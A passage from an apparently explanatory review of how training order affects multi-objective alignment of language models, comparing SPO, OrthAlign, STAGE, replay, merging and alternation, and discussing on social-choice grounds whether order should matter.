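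Lou and colleagues' main experiments put harmlessness first on the original dataset and helpfulness first on the altered one, so they don't compare the two orders on the same data. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did reverse the order in an adapted version of SPO, which it used as a baseline for its own method. The adapted version had 15 stages, one for each objective, running from easy to hard or from hard to easy. The table shows average scores on 16 tests.

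| Model | Before training | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.78 | 6.63 | 5.23 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 52.38 | 23.05 | 14.83 |

Llama's results differed by 8.2 points between the two orders, but both orders left the model far worse than before training. Tong and colleagues also divided the data by source, as a rough substitute for separate data on each objective. The comparison shows that this version of SPO was not robust to order, but it is weak evidence about the original method with two or three stages.

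### Keeping updates out of each other's way

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the directions in which a later stage can move the parameters. After the first stage, the method uses singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into directions ordered by strength. The second stage may change the matrix only along the weak directions, which had little effect on the first objective. The method does this by replacing the new gradient G with its projection ÛÛᵀG, where the columns of Û are the weak directions.

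The developer has to decide how many directions to leave open. Lin and colleagues artificially strengthen the weak directions, measure how much the first objective's reward falls, and open as many directions as they can while keeping at least two-thirds of that reward. In one test, the share of harmless replies fell from 93.8% with 12 open directions to 81.3% with 26.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than it looks. The theorem limits how much a safety score can rise, but the danger is that the score falls. Reversing the sign of the curvature would fix this problem but not a second one. The theorem assumes that the protected directions are defined by the curvature of the safety score, but the algorithm takes them from the first stage's weight changes, and the two sets of directions may not match.

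The experiment with the order reversed is more informative. Lin and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders. The harmless rate is the share of harmful requests that got a safe reply, and the helpful win rate comes from a judge model. (The third row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, so small differences from it mean little.)

| Training | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
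| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.5 | 77.2 |
| DPO, harmlessness then helpfulness | 66.5 | 72.3 |
| DPO, helpfulness then harmlessness | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.1 | 71.1 |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.7 | 61.9 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that OrthAlign is robust to order because the average of the two measures is similar in both orders (79.6 and 77.3). But each objective scored higher when it was trained last, harmlessness by about 5 points and helpfulness by about 9, so the nurse and the safety team would disagree about which model to release.

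OrthAlign also protected only one of the two objectives from later training. When harmlessness was trained first, OrthAlign kept nearly all of the gain, while plain DPO lost more than half of it. When helpfulness was trained first, OrthAlign kept no more of the gain than plain DPO did. Much of the order effect therefore remained. Lin and colleagues give no measure of spread for these runs, and the 5-point difference in particular might not reappear if the runs were repeated.

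### Adding objectives without dropping any

In *STAGE*, Tong and colleagues keep every earlier objective active. Training starts with one objective and adds the others one at a time. The reward at each stage is a weighted sum of all the objectives added so far, with more weight on those where the answer scores poorly. A new objective is added when the scores on the current ones have stopped fluctuating, or when a time limit runs out.

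Whatever the order, the last stage trains on the full set of objectives, so a long enough last stage should remove most of the order effect. In the one-parameter example, training on A alone takes the model to 1, and then training on A and B together moves it to −0.5. It reaches the same point if B starts alone. With the step size used before, ten joint steps shrink the gap between the orders from 2 to 0.012. A language model's loss is much more complicated, with many places where training can settle, so the same result isn't guaranteed.

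In Tong and colleagues' method, the first objective is active in all 15 stages and the last in only one. They report that small swaps in the middle of the order made little difference, but they did not test a full reversal. Adding their hard-to-easy ordering to the rest of the method raised the smaller model's average from 42.2 to 44.8, which suggests that order still matters.

STAGE was also compared with training on all the objectives at once, the closest thing here to a test of pooling. STAGE averaged 44.8 against 39.3 on the smaller model and 62.9 against 57.6 on the larger one. Most of that lead comes from two of the 16 tests, both from a benchmark of excessive refusal. On the other 14, simultaneous training did slightly better on average with the smaller model and slightly worse with the larger one. Each figure comes from a single run, so pooling may lower scores by less than the averages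 suggest.

### Replay, merging and random order

*Replay* mixes some earlier data into a later stage. If 10% of the last stage's loss comes from the other principal, the model in the one-parameter example ends at −0.93 when B goes last and at 0.5 when A does, so the gap shrinks from 2 to about 1.4. The gap disappears only when the last stage uses the full pooled mixture. STAGE provides indirect evidence that keeping old objectives active helps. Its sequential baselines did very badly, but they also differed from it in other ways. Replay requires extra training steps, and the developer has to keep the old data and choose how much of it to reuse.

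*Merging* avoids training in sequence. The developer trains a separate copy of the model for each principal, then averages the copies' parameters. The order of the principals doesn't matter, but the developer still has to choose how much weight each copy gets. Merging also requires one training run per principal, and conflicting copies can interfere with each other. Lou and colleagues merged a reward model that was 67% accurate on helpfulness with one that was 71% accurate on harmlessness. The merged model scored 51% and 48%, about the same as guessing. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, simple averaging gave a harmless rate of 56.3% and a helpful win rate of 63.3%, far below what each objective reached alone. A newer method that aligns the copies before merging them did better overall, with rates of 85.5% and 59.7%.

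A developer can also choose the order at random. This gives every principal the same chance of a good position, but the released model still reflects one order, and a principal who drew a bad position is still disadvantaged. Frequent alternation between principals works better. If the one-parameter model is trained in alternating single steps on A and B, the choice of who starts each round changes the final result by only 0.16, and a step size one tenth as large cuts that to 0.015. Frequent alternation is close to pooled training, so the developer must also choose how much weight to give each principal. Some chance variation from shuffling remains.

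### Should order matter?

The argument for removing order effects is equal treatment. Voting theorists call a rule *anonymous* if swapping the voters' names leaves the result unchanged. Similarly, if the safety team and the pharmacy chain have equal standing, swapping their places in the schedule should not change the result, because the engineers chose the schedule only for their own convenience. Removing order effects also leaves principals with no reason to lobby for a particular slot.

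Equal treatment is harder to define when people care about what others receive, as the safety team does about the nurse's answer. Stanford illustrates this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A prude would like nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it than let a libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. Suppose each may decide whether to read the book, and the group must follow any unanimous preference. The group's ranking is then a cycle in which the prude reading the book is preferred to the libertine reading it, which is preferred to nobody reading it, which is preferred to the prude reading it.

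If we use each principle in turn to eliminate an option, the order determines the result. If we apply unanimity first, we rule out the libertine reading the book, and the prude then leaves it unread. If we apply the libertine's right first, we rule out leaving the book unread, and under unanimity the prude then reads it. If we apply the prude's right first, we rule out the prude reading the book, and the libertine then reads it. Pooling the two people's preferences wouldn't settle which principle should come first.

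There are also good reasons for later data to count for more. If a regulator lowered the maximum dose of the painkiller, pooled training would treat the old figure as a competing opinion, and would favour it if most of the examples predate the change. A principal may also change its mind, as users do in conversation. Maura-Rivero and colleagues want future methods to follow changes in society's values, but gradually, since sudden shifts could make a model unstable or give adversaries something to exploit.

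Safety rules raise a different objection, because a developer may intend them to take priority over other principals' wishes. Developers already publish rules that later messages can't override. But training order is an unreliable way to give a rule priority, since even harmless later training can weaken refusals.

Priority can be built into pooled data instead of the training order. One of Lou and colleagues' baselines ranked harmlessness above helpfulness when labelling each pair, then trained on all the pairs together. It did poorly on helpfulness, but it labelled pairs of harmless answers at random, which discarded the information about which answer was more helpful. Labelling those pairs by helpfulness would keep both the priority and that information.

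In each of these cases, the developer can justify favouring one source without referring to its place in the sequence. The developer can act on that reason directly by deleting outdated examples, keeping only each principal's latest preferences, or labelling the data so that the safety rule takes priority. The remaining disagreements are between principals of equal standing, and order should not decide them. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs to record who supplied each example, and when, before it shuffles the data.
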